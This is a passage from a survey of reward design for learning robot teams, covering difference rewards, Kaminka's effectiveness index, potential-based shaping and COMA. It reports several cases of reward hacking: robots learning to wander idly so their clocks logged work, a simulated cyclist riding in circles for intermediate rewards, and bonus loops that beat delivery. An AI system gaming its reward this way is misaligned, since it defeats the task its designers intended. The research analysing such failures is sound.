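In a covering task, every equilibrium under the difference reward scores at least half the optimum. The equilibrium either covers or misses each place in the best arrangement. The places it covers are worth at most the equilibrium's score. Each missed place is assigned to some robot in the best arrangement, and that robot would switch to it if it were worth more than the robot's current difference reward. The missed places are therefore worth at most the sum of the difference rewards. That sum is also at most the team score, because a place adds to a difference reward only if exactly one robot covers it. The optimum is therefore at most twice the equilibrium's score. In 2002,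 Adrian Vetta proved a guarantee of this kind for a broader class of tasks.

The price of anarchy is the lowest ratio of an equilibrium's score to the optimal score across all tasks in a class, so a higher number is better. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) note in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that giving every robot the team score also guarantees only half the optimal score.

Some rewards that are not aligned do better. In *Covering Games*, Gairing (2009) found a rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. The rule gives a robot some reward for covering a place that another robot already covers. If up to ten robots can cover the same place, one robot on its own gets the full value, two get 41.8 percent each, and three get 25.4 percent each. The difference reward gives the full value to a robot on its own and nothing to robots that share a place.

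Ramaswamy and colleagues give the exact guarantee for any rule in which the share never rises with the number of robots. If f(j) is the share each of j robots receives and at most k can cover one place, the guarantee is

1 / (1 + χ), where χ is the largest of (k − 1) × f(k) and the values of j × f(j) − f(j + 1) for j from 1 to k − 1.

The difference reward has f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0, so χ is 1 and the guarantee is one half. If at most two robots can cover a place, the best rule gives each robot half the place's value when both cover it, so χ is 0.5 and the guarantee is two thirds. Under this rule, robot 2 in the example leaves C for A, where it gets 0.5. Robot 1's share at A falls to 0.5, so it moves to B, where it gets 1, and the team reaches the optimum. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) gives an exact guarantee for covering tasks in which one action can cover several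 places.

Rewarding overlap can lower the team's score, however. Suppose X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.4. Robot 1 can cover only X, but robot 2 can cover either. The team does best when robot 2 covers Y, for a score of 1.4. This arrangement is not an equilibrium under the half-share rule, because robot 2 gets 0.5 for joining robot 1 at X and only 0.4 for covering Y. It therefore joins robot 1, and the team scores 1. With the difference reward, robot 2 gets nothing at X, so it goes to Y.

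Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that designers cannot avoid this trade-off with rules of this form. If a rule guarantees 63 percent of the optimum in the worst equilibrium, then in some tasks its best equilibrium is also no better than about 63 percent. Rules that always make the optimum an equilibrium can guarantee at most half of it in the worst case. The choice depends partly on how the robots learn. The difference reward is clearly preferable with learning methods that lead a team to its best equilibrium. With other methods, an owner who cannot tolerate a bad result may prefer the higher worst-case guarantee.

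Giving the robots more information removes the conflict. In another design by Ramaswamy and colleagues, each robot compares the best uncovered place it could take with the best one available to a wider group of robots whose choices are linked to its own. If its own option is at least as good, it uses the difference reward. Otherwise, it uses Gairing's rule. Even the worst equilibrium then achieves at least 63 percent of the optimal value, and the optimum is always an equilibrium.

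The case for the difference reward is stronger when robots know less about each other's choices. In *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025) calculated the best rules for covering tasks when some robots cannot see what the others have chosen, and found that none beat the difference reward. In *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, Singh and Brown (2026) proved that any communication failure limits the guarantee to one half. The difference reward still achieves one half if, in every pair of robots, at least one can see the other's choice. These results apply only when an equilibrium exists, which is not certain when robots have different information.

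The one-half guarantee also depends on a second robot at the same place adding no more than the first. Singh and Brown also studied the opposite case, in which each additional robot adds at least as much as the one before. The best rule in that case rewards a robot with the full value of its place, whatever the other robots do. They left out tasks in which a robot on its own achieves nothing, because earlier work had found that the guarantee drops to zero for such tasks. Moving the crate is one of these tasks. If it were worth 1,000 instead of 10, two robots that fetch boxes would still be in equilibrium, with a team score of 2.

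## Building rewards from what each robot can sense

The difference reward is calculated from the team score, which many robots cannot observe. A foraging robot far from the nest has no count of the items its teammates have delivered, so it cannot determine whether the way it just avoided a collision helped the team. For about fifteen years, researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel have worked on a substitute that needs only a clock. Each robot measures how long it spends avoiding other robots and how long it then works undisturbed.

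### The effectiveness index

The robots in this work follow a fixed foraging program to search for items and carry them home. Each robot learns only which of several ready-made methods to use when it is about to collide with another robot. For example, it might back away or move off in a random direction. Every method works worse once the area is crowded enough, but the density at which this happens varies by method, so none is always best.

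A robot's run is then a series of cycles. Each cycle starts with an imminent collision, followed by A seconds of avoidance and P seconds of work until the next collision. In 2010, Kaminka, Erusalimchik and Kraus, in *Adaptive Multi-Robot Coordination*, proposed rewarding each robot according to its effectiveness index:

EI = (A + the cost of fuel and other resources used in avoidance) / (A + P).

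Later versions leave out the resource cost, so the index is the share of the cycle that the robot spends on avoidance. Despite the name, a lower index is better, and the robot's reward is −EI.

Kaminka and colleagues tested the index on 3 to 39 simulated robots that collected pucks in an area of about 5 by 5 metres. It did as well as the best fixed method and an earlier adaptive method that needed training beforehand. When fuel cost more than the robots had allowed for, it did significantly better than the earlier adaptive method. The researchers conjectured that the team does best when each robot minimises its own index.

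Kaminka and Douchan (2025) explain in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* that this is not true in general, using the example of a nest entrance. Some robots are trying to enter with items while others are trying to leave. The robots outside should back off, but doing so lengthens their avoidance time, so the index gives them an incentive to push forward.

Suppose one robot is outside, three are inside, and the cycle lasts 20 seconds whatever the robot outside does:

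| | It backs off | It pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| Its own avoidance time | 6 s | 2 s |
| Avoidance time of each robot inside | 2 s | 6 s |
| Total avoidance time | 12 s | 20 s |
| Its own index | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sum of the four indices | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Pushing in cuts the robot's own index to a third but costs the team 8 more seconds of work.

### Deriving an aligned index

Kaminka and Douchan first replace the team score with a quantity measured in time. If n robots run for T seconds, their coordination overhead is

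CO = (total avoidance time of all the robots) / T.

Suppose a robot earns a for every second of work, earns nothing during avoidance, and costs b per second throughout. The team score is then

G = aT(n − CO) − bnT.

(The paper has 1 in place of n, which does not affect the argument.) Every term on the right except CO is fixed, so the team maximises its score by minimising its overhead.

The next step links the overhead of the whole run to single collisions. In the nest example, the cycle's overhead is 12/20 = 0.60 if the robot backs off and 20/20 = 1.00 if it pushes in, which equals the sum of the four indices in each case. The same equality holds for any cycle that includes all the robots. The overhead of a run is the average of these sums, weighted by the length of each cycle, so it cannot be lower than the sum for the best possible cycle. If the same combination of methods always has the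 same result, the team can reach that minimum by repeating the best combination.

The aligned effectiveness index is the difference reward for this sum:

AEI = (sum of all the robots' indices) − (what the sum would be without this robot).

If the three robots inside would need only 1 second each to leave when nobody is outside, the second term is 3/20 = 0.15. The aligned index is then 0.45 for backing off and 0.85 for pushing in, so the robot should back off. When the robot's absence would not change the length of the cycle, the same index can be written as

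AEI = (A + the avoidance time it adds to the others) / (A + P).

For backing off, this is (6 + 3)/20 = 0.45. Kaminka and Douchan also consider defining "without this robot" to mean that the robot is present but spends the whole cycle on avoidance. That definition lowers the index by 1 under either method, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Robots that lower their aligned index one at a time can still stop at an equilibrium other than the best one, as they can with other difference rewards. In *Swarms can be rational*, Kaminka (2025) knows of no proof that robots learning independently will reach the best equilibrium, although they have often done well in his group's experiments.

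The derivation depends on several assumptions, all of which can fail on real robots:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A robot's gains are proportional to its working time | Some working time produces nothing |
| Costs are proportional to time | Two avoidance methods can take equally long but use different amounts of energy |
| The same combination of methods always has the same result | Robots often collect the nearest items first, so an hour of work yields less later on |
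| All the robots take part in every collision, and the cycle is equally long for all of them | Only robots close together collide, and one of them may not notice |
| An absent robot contributes nothing, and its absence does not change the length of the cycle | With one robot fewer, the others might resolve the collision sooner |

The first assumption matters most because it connects time to the team score. Kaminka reports that when their foraging program was ineffective, robots sometimes learned to move about doing essentially nothing, which their clocks recorded as work. This is reward hacking of the substitute score, and aligning each robot's reward more closely with the team's total working time would not prevent it.

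### Estimating the effect on others

A robot can time its own avoidance, but it cannot measure how much avoidance time it adds to the others. Kaminka and Douchan estimate this as the number of robots it affects, for instance those nearby at the time of the collision, multiplied by an assumed delay for each. They propose six values for the delay:

- zero, which gives the original index again;
- the robot's own avoidance time in this collision;
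- its average avoidance time over all its collisions;
- the mean of its average times for each method;
- the lowest of those averages;
- the highest of those averages.

All six estimates come from the robot's own experience, and none would solve the problem at the nest entrance described above. Suppose the robot's average avoidance time is 6 seconds when it backs off and 2 seconds when it pushes in. With the lowest average as the estimate, the index is (6 + 3 × 2)/20 = 0.60 for backing off and (2 + 3 × 2)/20 = 0.40 for pushing in. The robot still prefers to push in, because the estimate adds the same 6 seconds to both. If the estimate is instead its own avoidance time in this collision, the indices are 1.20 and 0.40, so it still prefers to push in.

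The estimate can still help if pushing in leads to another collision sooner. Suppose the next collision comes after 8 seconds when the robot pushes in and after 20 when it backs off. The original index is 2/8 = 0.25 for pushing in and 6/20 = 0.30 for backing off, so it favours pushing in. With the estimate, these become 8/8 = 1.00 and 12/20 = 0.60, and the robot backs off. The estimate acts as a penalty for each collision that rises with the number of robots nearby, so it discourages behaviour that causes frequent collisions in crowds. It cannot detect when one robot saves time by delaying another. The proof of alignment applies to the exact index, and Kaminka lists the size of the error in such estimates as an open question.

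### A warehouse simulator and small robots on a table

Kaminka and Douchan tested the rewards in Alphabet Soup, a warehouse simulator built by engineers at Kiva Systems, the robotics company that Amazon later bought. Items are letters and customers' orders are words. Robots carry buckets of letters to stations where the words are put together, and the team score is the number of letters placed. A central program assigned the tasks, so the robots learned only how to respond to collisions. Each run lasted 10 minutes, and the researchers scored the last 30 seconds.

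In the main tests, 20 robots chose between a 20-millisecond and a 2,000-millisecond version of one method, in which a robot heads in the most open direction. The researchers first fixed the proportion of robots using each version by hand. Teams did worst when every robot used the same version and best when roughly 30 to 50 percent used the shorter one. Robots that learned from the original index did better than these fixed mixtures.

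They then compared the original index with the estimated versions, using two learning algorithms. Ordinary Q-learning gives a one-second cycle the same weight as a one-minute cycle. The researchers' continuous-time variant uses a learning rate of 1 − e^(−t/τ) for a cycle of t seconds, so longer cycles count for more. With τ at 10 seconds, the learning rate is about 0.10 for a one-second cycle and 0.86 for a 20-second cycle.

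The original, unaligned index did best with ordinary Q-learning, while the approximation of the aligned index that used the robot's lowest average avoidance time did best with the continuous-time variant. These results alone therefore do not justify choosing the approximation over the simpler original index.

The physical tests used Krembots, cylindrical robots 6.5 cm across, on a 150 by 80 cm table. Eleven wooden cylinders served as stations where a robot could pick up an imaginary item, which it then took to a lit corner. The robots could not tell where they were, so they found the stations by wandering. They chose whether to head for open space for half a second or for 10 seconds. Each run lasted an hour, and the researchers counted the items delivered in the last 15 minutes.

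In the best four-robot team, every robot always used the half-second version. Robots that learned from the original index with the continuous-time variant came very close, and used the half-second version about 95 percent of the time. With eight robots, the best teams all used a mix of versions. In the first comparison, the best eight-robot team learned from the original index with ordinary Q-learning and used each version about half the time.

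Kaminka and Douchan do not state how many hour-long runs they made with each configuration, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are. The change between four and eight robots is still plausible. With few robots on the table, a short turn usually clears the way, and a 10-second detour mostly wastes time. On a crowded table, two robots that both make a short turn may soon meet again, while a longer detour by one leaves room for the other.

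### Why Balch found the opposite

Balch had found that uniform teams collected more objects than varied ones. Kaminka and Douchan believe their results differ from his because Balch's robots could tell each other where the objects and the home area were, while their own robots could not communicate. They did not test this explanation by adding communication to their robots.

The two studies also measured different kinds of variety. Balch's robots learned the whole foraging task, and their variety was associated with the noisy team reward. In the warehouse simulator, the robots differed only in how they avoided collisions, and in some tests the researchers set the mixture by hand. Those tests are better evidence that variety itself can help, although they cover only collision avoidance. The two findings are compatible if a team benefits when all its robots know how to find and deliver items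 but respond differently when they meet.

### When the substitute does better than the score

Even when a robot can observe the team score, it may learn better from a reward based on its own clock. In an earlier study with the same simulator, *Swarms Can be Rational*, Douchan, Wolf and Kaminka (2019) tested four rewards based on letters placed: the team's rate, the robot's own rate, an approximate difference reward and an approximate aristocrat utility. They ran each version more than 100 times. The difference reward did best of the four, but three combinations of a clock-based reward and a learning algorithm did better. Two of the three used the original index, which is not aligned.

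Kaminka suggests that time is a more sensitive measure. Many cycles end without the robot placing a letter, but every cycle has an avoidance time and a working time, so the robot learns something from each collision. The clock-based rewards' greater learnability may therefore have compensated for their weaker alignment. The comparison is imperfect because Douchan and colleagues used different learning settings for the two groups and had to approximate the difference reward for letters too.

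A newer version of the aligned reward also includes working time directly. It assumes that without this robot there would have been no collision, so the others would have worked through the whole cycle. For every second that another robot spends on avoidance, the team then loses the value of a second's work, β, and pays the cost of a second's avoidance, α. The reward for a cycle is

Δ = βP − αA − (α + β) × (total avoidance time of the other robots).

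The robot cannot observe the last term, so it estimates it by multiplying its own average avoidance time by the number of neighbours it senses. This estimate has the same weakness as before, since it does not reflect how the robot's latest action affected its neighbours.

### A learner that barely noticed the change of reward

*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) used this reward to study a different problem, the small memory of cheap robots. A Krembot has 128 kilobytes of working memory and eight range sensors. If each sensor detects only whether a neighbour is close, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible situations. If it also detects which of eight directions the neighbour is heading in, there are 9⁸, or about 43 million.

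Their modular learner gives each sensor its own small learning process, which reduces the numbers of situations to 16 and 72. Each process proposes one of eight directions. A fixed procedure the researchers call the council combines the proposals into probabilities and uses them to draw a direction at random. All eight processes then receive the same reward, whatever each proposed.

The researchers tested the modular learner on 4 to 36 simulated Krembots in three arenas, with 12 simulated hours of training and 20 random starting arrangements for each team size. They compared it with R-learning and with a fixed procedure that steers toward the nearest open direction. R-learning is a relative of Q-learning that maximises average reward, and here it kept a full table of 256 situations. With one home base in the middle, all the methods did about equally well with up to 12 robots. R-learning did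 best in the most crowded conditions, and the modular learner did about as well as the fixed procedure. With the base in a corner, R-learning did worse than random choice when there were few robots, even though it used the approximately aligned reward. With two bases, the modular learner did better than random choice but not as well as the fixed procedure.

Shtossel and Kaminka then replaced the reward with P − A, the robot's own working time minus its own avoidance time. The modular learner did about as well as before, but R-learning did much worse. The researchers say they cannot yet explain why the modular learner did not also get worse.

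The modular learner's design may be one reason. When a sensor detects no neighbour, its process does not learn or choose anything and always proposes that sensor's direction. If only one of the eight sensors detects a neighbour, seven proposals are fixed and the reward can influence only the eighth. Since the council gives every proposal equal weight, the robot mostly heads for open space whatever its reward. This would fit the modular learner's similarity to the fixed procedure in two of the arenas. The reward should matter more in dense crowds, where neighbours block several sensors at once.

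If this is right, the modular learner's steady results are weak evidence that robots can do without an aligned reward. In R-learning, the choice of direction depends entirely on the reward, and the penalty for neighbours made a large difference even though it was only a rough estimate. A simple check would be to replace the modular learner's learned proposals with random ones. If the robots still collected about as many items, the fixed proposals would account for most of the modular learner's performance.

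## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the task

A robot can't learn from a reward until it receives one, however well the designer divides the credit. Suppose a robot must choose the right one of four behaviours eight times in a row to make a delivery, and any wrong choice sends it back to the start. If it chooses at random, it succeeds on average once in 4⁸ = 65,536 attempts, which takes about 45 days at a minute per attempt. Until then, every reward and every entry in its table is 0, so Q-learning changes nothing. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that when a learner's estimates start too low, the time it needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions.

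Designers often use shaping, which adds rewards for steps they expect to lead to success. Shaping can make learning much faster, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Matarić's foraging robots

In her doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) trained up to four wheeled robots with grippers to collect pucks and take them home. Each robot chose among four behaviours: wandering, moving away from other robots, going home and resting. It knew whether it was holding a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock indicated night, the time to rest. These four conditions give 16 situations, so with four behaviours the table has 64 entries. Matarić programmed grasping, dropping and obstacle avoidance directly.

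She used three kinds of reward:

- **Events.** A robot gained by grasping a puck, dropping it at home or waking up at home, and lost by dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else.
- **Progress.** A robot holding a puck gained by getting closer to home and lost by moving away.
- **Interference.** A robot near another one gained by increasing the distance between them, and lost otherwise.

The robots added up the rewards each behaviour had earned in each situation. They tried untested behaviours first and then chose the behaviour with the highest total. Matarić ran 20 trials of 15 minutes with each of three set-ups, and measured how much the robots learned of the best policy, which she had worked out by hand.

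| Reward | Learning method | Share of the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck home | Q-learning | At most a third |
| Events | Adding up rewards | About 60 percent |
| Events, progress and interference | Adding up rewards | At least two thirds |

Robots with the delivery reward learned only the few choices that brought a reward quickly and reliably. They also used a different learning method from the other robots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The other two set-ups shared a learning method, but the progress and interference terms, as well as supplying rewards, ended any behaviour that made no progress for a while so that the robot tried another. This may account for some of the improvement.

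Matarić also wanted the progress term to reduce the effect of lucky successes. A robot that wanders into the home area with a puck is rewarded for wandering, although wandering is a poor way to get home. With the progress term, going home earns rewards along the way, and these soon outweigh the reward for an occasional lucky delivery. Although their position estimates were often wrong, the robots quickly learned what to do when carrying a puck. They took longer to learn when to search for pucks, for which there was no measure of progress.

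These results measure agreement with Matarić's own policy, and she does not report how many pucks the robots delivered in each set-up. Faster learning does not necessarily lead to more deliveries, as Balch found with foraging robots trained on shaped rewards.

### Rewards for helping others

Matarić (1997) used extra rewards to teach four robots behaviour that mainly helped their teammates. The robots had to learn to give way to each other and to broadcast where they had found pucks. Each robot also broadcast what it was doing and what reward it was getting. Robots within range earned a reward for copying a neighbour's behaviour and received a share of its rewards. For example, when one robot gave way and the other reached its goal, the robot that gave way received a share of the reward.

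All four robots learned both habits in more than 90 percent of trials, taking 20 to 25 minutes on average, and the group collected its pucks faster. Because only nearby robots shared rewards, teammates that a robot could not have affected added little noise to its reward.

In another experiment in the same paper, two six-legged robots pushed a box toward a light. The box was too large for either to push there alone. Both received the same reward, based on changes in the direction and distance of the light. They took turns choosing the actions for both robots, so each change resulted from one robot's decision. The robots learned the intended policy in more than 85 percent of trials, in 7.3 minutes on average.

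In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), Matarić observes that reinforcement learning methods hide knowledge of the task in the reward function, often ad hoc. Her own rewards contained a lot of this knowledge. If a designer gets the reward slightly wrong, the robots may learn a different task from the one intended.

### How a bonus changes the task

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 5 for each delivery, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each pick-up. Dropping an object has no reward or penalty. The robot picks up an object at step 0, delivers it at step 10, and returns for the next one at step 20. It could instead keep dropping the same object and picking it up again, which takes two steps each time.

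With a discount factor of 0.9, repeated pick-ups are worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

Repeated deliveries, including the bonus, are worth

(1 + 5 × 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 3.12.

The robot earns the most from this reward by never delivering anything. This is the same mistake as giving the loading bay its own reward, except that here the robot has to keep moving to collect the reward.

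A bonus below about 0.48 would be safe in this example, but if home were twice as far away, the limit would fall to about 0.15. To choose the bonus, the designer would need to know how long deliveries take, which might change during a run as the robots clear the nearest objects.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, but it learned to ride in circles, collecting intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal (recounted in Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014, *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a soccer example, in which a robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball may earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

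### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a form of bonus that cannot create such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which represents how promising the state is. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor the robot already uses. The robot gains when it enters a promising state, and pays when it leaves.

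In the pick-up example, let Φ be 1 while the robot holds an object and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, picking up an object earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and dropping it earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. If the robot drops the object one step after picking it up, the −1 is discounted to −0.9, and the two bonuses cancel.

Over a delivery, the added rewards are 0.9 for the pick-up, −0.1 for each of the nine steps on which the robot carries the object, and −1 for the step on which it delivers it. After discounting, these also add up to zero.

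| Reward | Value of repeated pick-ups | Value of repeated deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per delivery | 0 | 1.98 |
| 5 per delivery and 1 per pick-up | 5.26 | 3.12 |
| 5 per delivery and potential-based shaping | 0 | 1.98 |

The general proof works the same way. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the robot's choices cannot affect it because s₀ is the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

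When a run ends, the potential of its last state does not cancel, so a robot whose run stopped just after a pick-up would keep the 0.9. The potential at the end of the run must therefore be zero. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues ensure this by adding a last step that takes every agent to a state with zero potential.

Although the bonuses cancel, they help because they arrive early. The robot gets 0.9 as soon as it picks up an object, long before its first delivery. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose table entries start higher by Φ(s). The two also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual selection rules, which depend only on differences between the entries for a state. The potential is a first guess about the value of each state, which experience then corrects. Wiewiora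 suggests that a designer whose robot uses a table should put the guess in the table instead of adding bonuses.

### Several robots learning together

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to teams in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the other robots' policies stay fixed, shaping changes the value of each of a robot's policies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The robot's best responses therefore stay the same, and so do the team's equilibria. This holds whether the designer shapes one robot's reward or every robot's, and each robot can have its own potential.

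However, shaping can affect which equilibrium the robots reach. The two robots in the earlier example score 10 by moving a crate together or 1 each by fetching boxes, and their reward is the team score. Both fetching boxes is an equilibrium, and so is both moving the crate. In each run, a robot walks to the crate or the boxes and then works there. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 6 at the crate and 0 everywhere else.

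A robot that goes to the crate alone gets 6 on arrival, 1 from its teammate's box, and −6 when the run ends. Its total is 1, compared with 2 if it had fetched a box, so fetching boxes is still an equilibrium. But by Wiewiora's result, the robot behaves as if its initial estimate for working at the crate were 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, three visits without its teammate reduce this estimate to 3.5, 2.25 and then about 1.6, which is below the 2 for fetching a box. If its teammate, which has the same potential, turns up on one of those visits, they move the crate and both learn that going there is worthwhile. If the designer had put the potential on the boxes instead, the robots might have settled on fetching boxes without ever meeting at the crate.

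A plain bonus of 6 for reaching the crate would be more reliable here. A robot alone at the crate would then get 7, so fetching boxes would no longer be an equilibrium. But if the crate turned out to need three robots, the two robots would wait beside it and get 6 points each while the team scored nothing. Potential-based shaping avoids that result, but it leaves the bad equilibrium in place.

Devlin and Kudenko tested these effects in a game for two Q-learners. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe path, which always earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, each agent picks one of two actions. They earn 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. The researchers ran 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

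Without shaping, the agents ended up matching their actions 72 percent of the time. With a potential that favoured matching, they did so 100 percent of the time, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever were. With a potential that favoured mismatches, they ended up matching 0 percent of the time. These agents settled on the safe path, presumably because they kept losing 10 on the risky one. They did not settle on mismatching, since that is not an equilibrium.

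Agents given ordinary bonuses for entering certain states, including 30 for a mismatch, learned to mismatch. Excluding the bonuses that both outcomes shared, a mismatch earned 30 − 10 = 20, more than the 10 for a match.

In *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) applied the same approach to a more complicated game, simulated robot soccer, in which players had to keep the ball from their opponents. They tried three kinds of shaping, including ones that encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles, and found that shaping could reduce the players' learning time.

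### Shaping a difference reward

A difference reward tells a robot whether its own behaviour helped, and a potential can guide it toward places where it could help. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined the two by giving each agent

D_i + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The first test was a version of the bar problem, with 100 agents on a beach divided into five sections. A section with x visitors was worth x × e^(−x/7), so the best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. Each agent could stay where it was or move to a neighbouring section. The potential assigned each agent to a section to produce this arrangement.

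Agents with the combined reward settled 23.8 times faster than agents with the difference reward alone. This speedup reflects the choice of potential as much as the method, because the designer had nearly given the agents the solution. A potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections made the final result worse than using no potential. Even then, the combined reward did about as well as the team reward with the best potential the researchers tried.

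The other test gave the agents much less help. Four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points of interest near the corners. The potential was each agent's distance from the centre, which encouraged exploration but did not reveal where the points were or which was most valuable. On a 100 × 100 grid, where 5 percent of actions failed, the combined reward led to a team score 196 percent higher than the difference reward alone did.

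The unshaped difference reward probably did worse than the combined reward on the large grid because an observation from more than ten squares away was worth nothing. Although the difference reward was aligned with the team score, an agent in the middle of the grid got 0 whichever way it moved. Agents rewarded for their own observations also did better on this grid, though not as well as those with the combined reward.

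For designers who have no useful guess, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues suggest giving every agent the team reward and using the score the team would get without that agent as the potential. This potential changes as the other agents move, whereas the earlier proofs assumed a fixed one. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) show in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the guarantee still holds if the algorithm calculates a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts that same number when the agent leaves. In both tests, the method from Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues did significantly better than the team reward alone but not as well as the combined reward.

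The automatic potential has a theoretical advantage because it keeps the equilibria of the team reward. The combined reward keeps the equilibria of the difference reward, which can differ from the team reward's in tasks with several steps, where teammates may react to what a robot did earlier. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues recommend the automatic potential to designers who need to preserve the team reward's equilibria, and the combined reward to those who mainly want good performance.

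### Limits of the guarantee

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for the designer's objective, even if that objective is flawed. For example, if automated cars can raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps, they can still do so after shaping, and a well-chosen potential may help them learn this strategy sooner.

The guarantee also does not extend to other bonuses, such as Matarić's reward for grasping a puck. Her robots could not easily exploit it, because she had programmed when they dropped a puck and penalised drops away from home. Her progress term is closer to the potential-based form that the guarantee covers. If the gain for a metre toward home equals the loss for a metre away, going back and forth adds no net reward, apart from the effect of discounting. But a robot that delivers its puck keeps the reward it gained on the way, which it would lose with a potential.

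Some other bonuses are harmless in a particular task, as a pick-up bonus of 0.4 would be in the example with home ten steps away. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out every change to a reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. In practice, many designers add bonuses without a guarantee that the best policies will stay the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), a study of a simulated running robot, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used simpler, direct bonuses, and that most research on potential-based shaping had been limited to grid worlds and other small problems. A designer who uses direct bonuses has to check that the robots are still doing the intended task.

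Finally, the proofs compare policies by their value and do not cover how long a robot takes to find a good one. A poor potential works like a poor first guess, which a single robot can correct if it has enough time, though Matarić's robots had only 15 minutes. In a team, more time may not help, because the robots can settle into a bad equilibrium before they have corrected the guess. Devlin and Kudenko's badly shaped agents settled on the safe path within about 10,000 episodes and did not return to the better outcome in the next 90,000.

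## Giving everyone the team reward and letting the algorithm divide the credit

Difference rewards and shaping both require the designer to work out what reward each robot should learn from. Since 2017, much of the research on learning teams has avoided this by giving every robot the same team reward and having the learning algorithm estimate what each robot contributed.

Besides noise, the algorithm faces the "lazy agent" problem, named in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017). Suppose two soccer players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one happens to become the better shooter. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs. Sunehag and colleagues found the same pattern when a single learner controlled two agents in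 a simulated maze. One agent did the useful work while the other stayed passive, because the second agent's exploration got in the first one's way.

### Training together, acting alone

Most of these algorithms use shared information only during training. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that training often takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where the algorithm can use the full state and every robot's observations. Each robot's policy uses only what that robot has sensed and done, so after training it can run on the robot alone, without the parts of the algorithm that need the full state.

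This works well for teams trained in simulation. It would be harder for robots that keep learning after deployment, like the Krembots that timed their own collisions, unless something can observe the whole team.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced an algorithm called COMA. During training, all the robots share a critic, a neural network that estimates Q(s, u), the total team reward to expect if the team takes joint action u in state s. Robot i learns from its advantage,

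A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(a) × Q(s, (u_−i, a)).

The sum covers every action a that robot i could have taken, π_i(a) is the probability that the robot would have taken that action, and u_−i stands for the other robots' actions, which stay fixed.

Suppose each robot in the crate example (10 for moving the crate together, 1 for each box) chooses by coin toss. If robot 1 goes to the crate while robot 2 fetches a box, the team scores 1. Robot 1 could have raised the team's score to 2 by fetching a box, so its advantage is 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = −0.5. Robot 2 could have raised it to 10 by joining robot 1, so its advantage is 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = −4.5. Both robots received the same reward, but COMA discourages robot 2's choice much more strongly.

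This advantage has the same form as the aristocrat utility, which was awkward to use as a reward because it changes whenever the robot's own habits change. Foerster and colleagues avoid this problem by using the advantage only to adjust the policy. Suppose a robot goes to the crate with probability p. A standard policy update pushes it toward the crate with weight 1 − p when it goes there, and away from the crate with weight p when it doesn't. If the algorithm adds a constant b to the reward in both cases, the average effect is p(1 − p)b − (1 − p)pb = 0. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that the algorithm can subtract anything that does not depend on the robot's own action.

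With an accurate critic, COMA's updates are therefore the same on average as those from the plain team reward, but less noisy. COMA thus also keeps the team reward's bad equilibria. If robot 2 goes to the crate less than a tenth of the time, robot 1 does better on average by fetching boxes, and COMA will train it to do that.

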